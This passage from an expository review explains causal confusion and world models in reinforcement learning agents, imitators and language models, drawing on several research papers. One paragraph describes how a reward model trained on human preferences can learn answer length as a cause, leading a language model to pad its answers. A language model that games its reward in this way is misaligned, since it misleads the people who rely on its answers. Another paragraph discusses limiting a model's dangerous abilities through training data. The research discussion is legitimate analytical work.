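| Chance of taking the right step | Share of visits with the key | Value with key | Advantage with key | Value without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

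If the weight is the value, each successful trip to the door strengthens the habit of stepping right by the same amount, no matter how many came before. Stepping right without the key has a weight of zero, so the mistake produces no correction. If the weight is the advantage, successful trips soon become familiar and have almost no effect, while the rare mistake strongly discourages stepping right.

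Suau proves that this is a general property of the advantage:

A = (1 − p) × (Q − average value of the alternatives)

Here p is the share of one exact combination of situation and action among all the cases the network treats as the same situation. In the first row, the agent has the key and steps right in 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6 per cent of its visits. The alternatives have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523 = 0.305, as in the table. A combination gets less weight as it becomes more common, which partly offsets how often it appears in the training data.

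In experiments on the same three kinds of environment, PPO agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained with values did badly in the altered ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, in which PPO failed all three tests even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes the earlier failures to the fact that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the benefit of using them. When Suau compared agents with and without this rescaling, those with it did badly in the altered Key2Door. Larger batches helped agents trained with values in two of the environments but made little difference in the maze.

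Suau also tested whether the agents still used the signal in the maze by switching its colour in their memory and measuring how much their choices changed. After 100,000 training steps, agents trained with values largely ignored it except at the start, while agents trained with advantages used it throughout. The agents trained with advantages also kept taking many different routes, so it is hard to tell whether the weighting preserved their use of the signal directly or by keeping their experience varied. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and says using the advantage doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes.

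## What imitators and language models can do once they act

A reinforcement-learning agent learns the effects of its actions by trying them. An easier way to build an agent is to train a model to predict what an expert will do next, then have it carry out the predicted action. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess, and one that predicts the next word of human writing can answer questions. During training, such a model learns only from records of people's behaviour. When it acts, it intervenes, and its predictions may no longer be correct even if they were correct for the expert.

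### The brake light

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is trained on images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network trained with the dashboard covered drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network trained with the dashboard visible has learned to brake when the light is on.

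An invented example shows why training favours this mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes in 100 of them, in ten stretches of ten. The light shows whether the brake was down a moment earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only at the first moment of each stretch and the first moment after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98 per cent accurate. A rule based on pedestrians in the road might reach only 95 per cent, because pedestrians are hard to spot. But a car that follows the light and starts with its brake up will never brake, because only braking turns the light on.

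The light and the braking are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment before. To drive safely, the network needs P(brake | do(light)), the probability that the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand. That probability is the same whether the light is switched on or off. More recordings from the same driver would not expose the error, just as more records from the first hospital would not.

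One symptom of this problem is that extra information makes the imitator perform worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the network's inputs. Networks without this input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

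They point to the same pattern in earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied widely.

De Haan and colleagues propose a repair that uses a small number of interventions. Each of n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to handle all of them by hiding a random subset of its inputs at each step and giving it a record of which ones were hidden. Then they let it act with different subsets, recorded the total reward each time, and used a simple regression to estimate which inputs to keep. On the hopping robot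 and a task with a simulated car, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. Another imitation method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on the robot.

They also tried asking the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagreed most. This helped in the same two tasks but not in the Atari games. Both versions work best when each input is either a cause or a distraction, not a mixture of the two. When the researchers mixed the inputs of the car task, performance fell. They tested the repair only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves, so it is less certain how well it would work on a real dashboard.

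### A trader who always profits

A network can also be misled by its own output. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a stock trader with a private source of information. The trader always knows whether a price is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. Suppose a model learns from 100 of these trades without seeing the private information. The records show 50 purchases and 50 sales, all followed by a profit, so the model learns

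P(profit | buy) = P(profit | sell) = 1

These are perfect forecasts of the expert's results. If the model now trades by imitating the expert, it buys half the time and sells half the time, without knowing which way the price will go. Its true chances are

P(profit | do(buy)) = P(profit | do(sell)) = 1/2

The expert's purchase is a sign that the price will rise. When the model buys, it still predicts a guaranteed profit, even though its own purchase indicates nothing about the price.

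Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already analysed this error, which they call a self-delusion, with a game in which one box holds a prize and another a frog. Their remedy is to treat what the model observes as evidence and what it does as an intervention. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result, and read ∝ as "is proportional to". A predictor that watches an expert should update by the rule

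P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

A model that chose the action itself should drop the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) measures how much the expert's choice reveals about the hidden fact. The result of the model's own choice reveals something about that fact, but the choice itself does not.

A model that mistakes its own choices for evidence can let them outweigh evidence from the world, as another of Ortega and colleagues' examples shows. One of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that imitates this expert without knowing the best machine happens to play machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any one of the others, by three (0.25/0.75),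 which lowers the probability that it is best from 20 to 8 per cent. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together the two updates double the odds, and the probability rises to 33 per cent instead.

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, a model of this kind played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. The model favoured a wrong machine in two of its three runs. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it was mostly playing machine 1 by the end of each run. The corrected procedure is equivalent to Thompson sampling, the algorithm from the casino example.

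Language models face the same problem because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the dish on the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then answers "cheeseburgers" when asked again. In human writing, a person who states what is on the menu has usually read it, so a model trained on that writing treats the statement as good evidence about the menu, even when the model itself produced it. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that can't determine who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then continues as if someone who knew the author had written the name. Both groups suggest that this contributes to false statements by language models, but neither measured how much. The effect should be small when the fact is easy to infer from the rest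 of the text, for example if the user has pasted in the paper's title page.

One solution, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, is to have the expert advise the model during training. After the model acts, the expert says what they would have done, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that action. If the model buys in a falling market, the expert still recommends selling. The training data then contain purchases in both rising and falling markets, so a purchase no longer predicts a rise.

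Recordings of the expert can't replace the expert's presence. If the model buys where the recorded trader sold, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a purchase. Switching to a recording that begins with a purchase wouldn't help, because every such recording comes from a rising market. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitating an expert from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden facts, however many recordings there are.

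### The three-card game

In the trading example, the model is wrong about a hidden fact in the past. Douglas and colleagues found that a model can also choose badly because of what it predicts about its own future actions. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and starting with a diamond but playing a heart later always loses.

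Suppose a model learns from 800 games by players who choose at random. Of the 400 games that start with a diamond, a quarter continue with two more, so 100 win. Of the 400 that start with a heart, 200 win. A common way to get good play from such a model is to ask which card a player would choose given that they go on to win. The answer for the first card is

P(diamond | win) = 100/300 = 1/3

The model therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. This matches the winners in its data but is a poor strategy for the model itself. After a diamond, a random player wins only a quarter of the time. The model would win every time, because it would play two more diamonds, the only cards consistent with winning from there. In effect, it chooses its first card as though a random player would choose the others.

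The effect of opening with a diamond depends on who plays the rest of the game, as win rates in records of Go do, so a prediction can be right for the recorded players and wrong for the agent using it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

### Retraining on the model's own results

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own actions and their real results can fix both problems without an expert. If the trading model makes 100 trades, about 50 will be profitable, so after retraining it will predict a profit half the time.

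Retraining removes the false forecast, but the model still lacks the information needed to predict when to buy. An accurate forecast is still useful for deciding whether to trade at all. If good trades earn £10, bad ones lose £12, and the two are equally common, the original model would predict a gain of £10 per trade, while the true average is a loss of £1. The retrained model would predict that loss, so its user would know to stay out of the market.

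Their padlock experiment shows this difference. A player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches to match a code. Ten of the settings are always the same, and the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they always set those five switches correctly. A network trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open even after its own guesses. The researchers measured the gap between its predicted chance of success and the true one, on a scale where 0 means no gap. Retraining on the network's own games reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18, but raised its success rate only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A network trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. The network therefore got most of its skill from the experts' games, and training on its own games corrected its predictions.

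In the card game, the model's play also improves when the researchers repeatedly collect its games, retrain it on them, and ask it again for a winning player's choice, as the table shows.

| Rounds of retraining | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |

Each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, because the player now always wins after opening with a diamond but wins only half the time after opening with a heart. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches an optimal policy in any finite game with a yes-or-no reward, as long as the original model gives every action some chance in every situation. A move that the recorded players never made would keep a probability of zero however often the model was retrained.

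The researchers tested this idea on noughts and crosses with a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts a player's moves given the player's final result. They first trained the network on all 255,168 possible games. They then had it play as a winner against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
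|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The incoherence figures measure how much the network's choices change when it is told that it will win. They should eventually reach zero, because a network that already plays to win would not change its choices. They fell after the first round of retraining but rose after the second, and one ended higher than it began. This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. But the experiment provides much stronger evidence that retraining improves play than it does for the proposed explanation.

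### World models that leave something out

An agent's own experience is free of confounding only if its model keeps all the information its policy used to choose actions. Some models discard part of that information to save computation. They predict the reward for a planned series of actions without predicting the images the agent would see along the way. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) calls these partial models. MuZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games and Atari games, is a well-known example.

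In their example, an agent that goes into a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns nothing. Suppose the agent aims to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but for the sake of exploration does the opposite 5 per cent of the time. In its records, 95 per cent of hugs are with teddies. A partial model that sees only the actions "visit the forest, hug" therefore predicts

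0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925

An agent that decided in advance to hug whatever it met would actually average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even the best policy, which is to look at the bear before acting, averages only 0.5. If staying at home gives a reward of 0.6, the agent should stay there, but a planner using the partial model would send it into the forest. The model is wrong because it leaves out the bear, which influenced both the action and the reward, just as the first hospital's records left out severity.

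In Rezende and colleagues' solution, the model can predict something between the agent's observations and its action, rather than the bear. For example, it can predict what the agent intends to do before exploration changes the choice. The agent intends to hug half the time, and hugging then earns 1. The other half of the time it intends to run, and hugging then earns −0.5. Averaging over the intentions gives the correct values, 0.25 for always hugging and 0.5 for following the intention. This is a back-door adjustment, with the intention in place of severity. It works here because programmers can inspect every step of an agent's computation and record the intention, whereas a doctor's reasons may be hard to recover. The agent must also explore, because otherwise it would never act against its intention.

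In tests on a simplified Pac-Man game, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less than planning with the corrected one. In a three-dimensional maze with food on a random side, the uncorrected model generated food too often at the end of an imagined journey, while the corrected model generated it about half the time, which is the correct rate. Rezende and colleagues call a model causally correct for a given set of interventions if it remains accurate under all of them. This is close to what an effect predictor does. Their correction covers changes in the agent's policy but not changes to the environment.

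### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that, despite the failures above, an imitator can cope with causes its training data never showed if the people it imitates were running experiments and it can run experiments too.

The main task has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. The agent gets five turns in which to set a variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others change. It is then told which variable to maximize. In the training records, an expert sets each variable once, works out the graph and takes the best action. The agent is a network trained only to predict the expert's actions.

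In every training graph, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. The network had a separate input and action for each variable, so its design gave it no information that D could have the role that A or B had in training. It still earned close to the maximum reward in the new graphs, including those where the best way to raise E was to set D.

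Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler rules could explain this. One rule repeats the experiment that gave the target its highest value. Another repeats the experiment that changed the target most, but reverses the sign if the target fell. Suppose the target is E, D is half of C, and E is twice D, except that the task shrinks negative results to a fifth of their size. If an agent sets C to 4, then D becomes 2 and E becomes 4. If it sets D to −4, E becomes −1.6. Under both rules, the agent would set C to 4 again. An agent that had worked out the graph would set D to 4, which makes E equal to 8. Two more rules used only correlations in the agent's observations. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any of the four rules.

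In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations left out of the training data. Follow-up tests confirmed that it could not succeed at test time without intervening.

This result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that expert recordings are not enough in general. The stock trader acted on private information, but the expert in the five-variable task started without knowing the graph and learned it from experiments whose results are all in the record. An imitator therefore has the same information as the expert, and its own choices aren't evidence of anything only the expert knew. If the trader had bought a single share each morning to see which way the price was moving, and traded on the result in the afternoon, a model could have learned to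 do the same.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Their graphs are small and contain no feedback loops, the list of possible experiments is short, and the expert is nearly perfect. They expect active learning to produce more robust strategies than imitation, and they say confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

Reinforcement learning had already produced similar skills. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on tens of thousands of five-variable graphs, each with one variable hidden. In each episode, the network had four turns to gather information. The environment then set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. They then tested the network on 408 graphs it had never seen, without changing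 its weights.

Separate versions of the network trained on different kinds of information. One version received only observational data. It could choose a variable and see cases in which that variable happened to equal 5. This version earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations. When a variable is set to −5, that strategy treats the value as a sign of what caused it, like someone who expects a storm after pushing a barometer's needle down. The network's advantage appeared only when the variable being set normally had a cause among the other variables.

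An interventional version, which could set variables itself, did better than the observational one when a hidden common cause was involved. A counterfactual version had to work out what would have happened in the previous turn under a different intervention. It did better than the interventional version when chance disturbances in that turn determined which variable was highest. Each kind of information therefore helped where theory predicts it should.

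The observational version's rewards in training depended on what happened after the environment had set a variable, so it learned from the results of millions of interventions, much as Do-PFN learned from simulated ones. Its success therefore doesn't show that causal skill can come from observations alone. Lampinen and colleagues' network got its interventional data from the expert's experiments. Both networks also learned how the graphs in their tests were likely to behave, and neither study shows that the skill would carry over to a very different kind of system.

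### Language models as parrots or experimenters

A language model's training text also contains reports of many experiments, and researchers disagree about what a model can learn from them. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that large language models cannot be causal, even if they sometimes answer causal questions correctly. Text contains statements about causes, such as "smoking causes cancer", and these correlate with other statements, so a model can learn to produce them as it learns any other pattern in language. The paper describes this with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables stand for causal facts about other structural causal models. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions when their training text contains such correlations, and so only recite causal knowledge. In their tests, the models of the time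 did not recite it well.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that reading about an experiment differs from learning from observational data. They add that text records how people experiment as well as what they find. For example, someone may describe fixing a faulty program by changing one setting, running the program again and checking whether the error went away. A model might learn this method and apply it to a fault that nobody has written about.

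The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. They described a game to it in words. Three identical objects appear, and the player changes the colour, shape or texture of one so that it stands out. Choosing that object earns a reward only if the changed feature is the one that counts in this game. After three such trials, the player sees three new objects, one with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture, and must choose the one that earns the reward. The model saw four worked examples in which, for instance, only colour or shape counted, and then played games in which texture counted.

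Chinchilla could choose correctly for the new feature only when the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success with the familiar features but did not generalise to the new one. The test was favourable to the model in some ways, since the model chose from short lists of actions and the researchers had selected examples that worked well on the familiar features.

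The result is evidence against the idea that a language model can only recite causal facts from its training text, since Chinchilla's training text could not have contained the feature that mattered in a newly invented game. It is weaker evidence against the view that the model was imitating, because the examples spelled out the procedure it had to follow. Choosing the right action meets the least demanding standard for a causal model, but the game provides no evidence that the model could also answer counterfactual questions about particular cases.

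A related experiment shows how explanations can help a learner that cannot experiment. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in a simulated room where the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, either shape or texture. When the researchers later separated the features, these agents chose by the one their explanations had mentioned. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could supply what Pearl finds missing in machine learning, a reference to the world outside the data. But the rewards were equally consistent with every explanation, so an agent given a false one would have learned the wrong rule just as readily.

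### What further training can repair

Most language models that people use differ from Chinchilla because developers train them further on their own output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training works partly because it reduces the errors in the trading and card examples. Lampinen and colleagues expect it to make causal strategies more robust. Both ideas are plausible extensions of theory and small experiments, but neither group tested them on a full-scale language model.

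Whether the repair works depends on what the model learns about the results of its actions. The trading model improves because it learns from the market whether each trade made money. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a developer adds a language model's writing to its training text without checking whether the writing is true, retraining will only confirm the model's errors.

Human feedback falls between these cases. Suppose four people are equally likely to have written a paper, and the model names one at random. If the raters look up the answer, they will reject three guesses in four, and training will favour admitting uncertainty if the raters prefer that to a wrong name. If they don't look it up and prefer confident answers, training will reward guessing.

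Many developers also train a second model to predict people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. This reward model can also have causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* describes research on three robot tasks in which reward models learned the wrong causes of people's preferences, even when trained on many comparisons. If raters tend to prefer long answers because these are usually more complete, a reward model might learn to give higher scores for length itself, and a language model trained on those scores would pad its answers.

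Douglas and colleagues also see a possible use for the errors they describe. A developer might keep a powerful model from having some dangerous ability by choosing training data that make it mispredict what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. But their results imply that training the model on the actual consequences of its actions would gradually remove that protection.

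## Whether a capable agent must contain a causal model

One can also infer what an agent has learned from how well it performs, rather than from how it was trained. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent of any design must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

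Many systems adapt well to new situations without explicit causal reasoning, so a capable agent may not need a causal model. For example, an image classifier may recognise a cup in an unusual place because its designers built it to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. Richens and Everitt asked whether such shortcuts could replace causal knowledge altogether.

### Regret and shifts

An agent's regret is the average payoff of the best possible policy minus the average payoff of the agent's own policy. If a doctor's choices relieve an average of 4.6 points of pain per patient, and the best possible choices would relieve 5, the doctor's regret is 0.4.

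A distributional shift is a change in the environment that alters the probabilities of what the agent encounters. Richens and Everitt consider shifts produced by intervening on a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or swapping its yes and no values. They also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has taken place but can't retrain in the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions there without experimenting.

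The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects the payoff but not the circumstances on which the payoff depends. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore its environment. The variables must include all of their common causes, although the agent may observe only some of the variables, or none. Whoever wants to recover the model must also know the payoff of each decision in each set of circumstances.

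Under these assumptions, the best policies for all the mixtures together determine the causal graph, and its probabilities, for every variable that affects the payoff. Like the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, this holds in almost all cases. An exception would be a variable that changes the spread of pain across patients but not the average, because a doctor who cares only about the average would never respond to it. The recovered model is a causal Bayesian network, the middle of the three standards for a causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct network of this kind can work out low-regret policies for all the shifts.

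### Reading causes off a doctor's decisions

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who can't observe two diseases directly and must decide whether to give a painkiller. To put invented numbers on a similar case, suppose half of the patients in a ward have a virus that can cause inflammation. Inflammation affects 80 per cent of infected patients and 20 per cent of the others. The painkiller brings an inflamed patient a net benefit of 6 points and costs any other patient 4 points in side effects. The doctor can't test for either condition, so everyone gets the painkiller or no one does. If a share p of the patients is inflamed, the average benefit is

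6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

The painkiller is therefore worth giving when more than 40 per cent of patients are inflamed.

Suppose an investigator knows these payoffs but not how common the two conditions are or how they are related. The investigator can find out by changing the ward and watching what the doctor does. Eradicating the virus lowers the inflammation rate to 20 per cent, so the average benefit becomes −2 and a good doctor stops giving the painkiller. From this decision alone, the investigator can infer only that the rate is now below 40 per cent.

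To get the exact rate, the investigator mixes this shift with one in which every patient is inflamed and the benefit is 6. If the virus disappears with probability q and everyone becomes inflamed with probability 1 − q, the average benefit is −2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 8q. A good doctor therefore gives the painkiller when q is below 0.75 and withholds it when q is above 0.75. The investigator observes this switch and solves 0.75g + 0.25 × 6 = 0 for g, the unknown benefit when the virus disappears. The solution is g = −2, which means that 20 per cent of patients are inflamed when there is no virus. The same procedure works for other shifts.

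| Shift | Mixed with | Doctor switches at | Benefit of painkiller | Inflammation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus eradicated | Everyone inflamed | q = 0.75 | −2 | 20% |
| Everyone infected | No one inflamed | q = 0.50 | +4 | 80% |
| No change | No one inflamed | q = 0.80 | +1 | 50% |

Infection raises the inflammation rate from 20 to 80 per cent, so the virus causes inflammation. The last row also implies that half of the patients have the virus, because only then would the overall rate be 50 per cent. In larger problems, the proof repeats this reasoning, starting with the direct causes of the payoff and working backwards through the graph.

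No one could have learned this from the ward's ordinary records. Suppose instead that inflammation makes people vulnerable to the virus, so that 80 per cent of inflamed patients and 20 per cent of the others catch it. The records would be the same, with 40 per cent of patients having both conditions, 40 per cent neither, 10 per cent only the virus and 10 per cent only inflammation. But eradicating the virus would leave half the patients inflamed, and a good doctor would keep giving the painkiller. A doctor who knew only the records would have to guess what to do after eradication.

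Doctors with some regret switch less precisely. If the doctor may lose up to 0.4 points per patient, the switch in the first row can come anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.80, and the investigator's estimate of the inflammation rate will be between 14 and 25 per cent. For infected patients, the estimate will be between 73 and 89 per cent, so the investigator can still tell that the virus causes inflammation. The error could hide a weak effect, such as an increase from 20 to 24 per cent. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Their method leaves out any arrow it can't confirm, so it may miss weak causes but doesn't add false ones.

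The researchers tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The allowed regret was a percentage of the difference in expected payoff between the agent's two possible decisions. At 30 per cent, the method still found the right causal graph in about 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Instead of training agents, the researchers calculated the best decision and chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates imperfect agents, but it did not test whether trained agents meet the theorem's conditions.

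### What the premise requires

Most training doesn't guarantee low regret under so many shifts. A reinforcement-learning agent that practised only in the original ward would learn to give everyone the painkiller. This is the best policy there, so the agent's regret would be zero. If it kept that policy after the virus disappeared, it would lose 2 points per patient. Its behaviour in the original ward implies only that at least 40 per cent of patients are inflamed. The maze agent that failed on the ice because of policy confounding was also nearly optimal in the environment where it trained.

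Richens and Everitt argue that training in many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't perform well in all of them without one. They add that the incentive is not enough if the training data don't determine the model. For example, a program that diagnoses a disease from symptoms must represent which causes the other to stay accurate when either changes, but ordinary records generally can't show the direction. Symptom data from a place where someone has reduced the disease could help, since symptoms will become rarer there if the disease causes them.

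The theorem also leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions. In the ward, the investigator knows from the start what the painkiller does for each kind of patient and recovers only the relations among the other variables. The theorem also assumes that decisions don't change the circumstances, which excludes most reinforcement-learning problems, such as a robot moving objects. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to these problems, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. A later theorem covers actions that change the environment, but it applies to agents tested with new goals instead of new conditions.

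### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent can get from any state to any other. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

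The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in a set order, possibly with alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

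Richens and colleagues show how to recover the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and an investigator wants to find this figure from a robot's behaviour. The investigator gives the robot a goal that involves pressing the button ten times. The robot can achieve the goal in two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open at most r times, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open more than r times.

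| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at r = 3, so the button must work between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With 100 presses, a switch at r = 30 would narrow the range to between 29.6 and 30.6 per cent. The investigator needs only the robot's first move for each goal, so the robot never has to press the button during the test.

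For an imperfect agent that follows fixed rules, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. The limit is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at a depth of 901. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode accurate probabilities, if it does so on long enough goals.

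The formula allows large relative errors for rare events. If pressing the button breaks it one time in a thousand, the first of these agents could be wrong by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. That agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the button can break.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it is good only at goals that it must reach with its next step. It only has to identify the action most likely to succeed. If one button opens the door 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, it presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 90 and 10. Similarly, a program that always treats patients in the first hospital makes the right decision, but its policy doesn't reveal either recovery rate.

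The recovery method was tested on agents trained on random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

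### Causes within one time step

Because the agent sees the whole state, the recovered probabilities also describe the effects of its actions, by Schulte and Poupart's lemma. But Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities may not show how the parts of a state affect one another.

Suppose a robot's state includes the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle. Each hour the pressure is low or high with equal probability, and the needle matches it 90 per cent of the time, whatever the robot does. The world model gives 45 per cent for both low, 45 per cent for both high, and 5 per cent for each mismatch. It would give the same figures if the needle moved first and changed the pressure within the same hour. The robot can plan for any goal in its usual surroundings without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. But when someone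 holds the needle at low, the pressure will be low 50 per cent of the time if the pressure moves the needle, and 90 per cent of the time if the needle moves the pressure.

If holding the needle were one of the robot's own actions, the world model would include its result, which would settle the question. Otherwise the robot doesn't need the answer. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. They suggest that different abilities may require different levels of causal knowledge, forming a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents.

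### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The robot in these proofs always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. If an agent chooses partly at random, we can still recover the probabilities from its choices as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent can always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between two incompatible outcomes, and its choices would then give no information about the door.

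Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The investigator can ask the robot to choose between the door opening on a single press and staying shut for several presses in a row. If the door opens on 30 per cent of presses, opening once is less likely than staying shut three times (0.7³ = 34 per cent) but more likely than staying shut four times (0.7⁴ = 24 per cent). If the robot chooses staying shut when the number of presses is three but opening when it is four, the rate is between about 28 and 32 per cent.

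The extension to hidden states covers even a robot that can't see whether the door has opened. This seems paradoxical, but it works because the goals refer to the real state of the door. Only the robot's first move requires knowledge of the door. After that, it can act at random until it has pressed the button often enough, since there is no time limit. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. A robot that saw nothing could then be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

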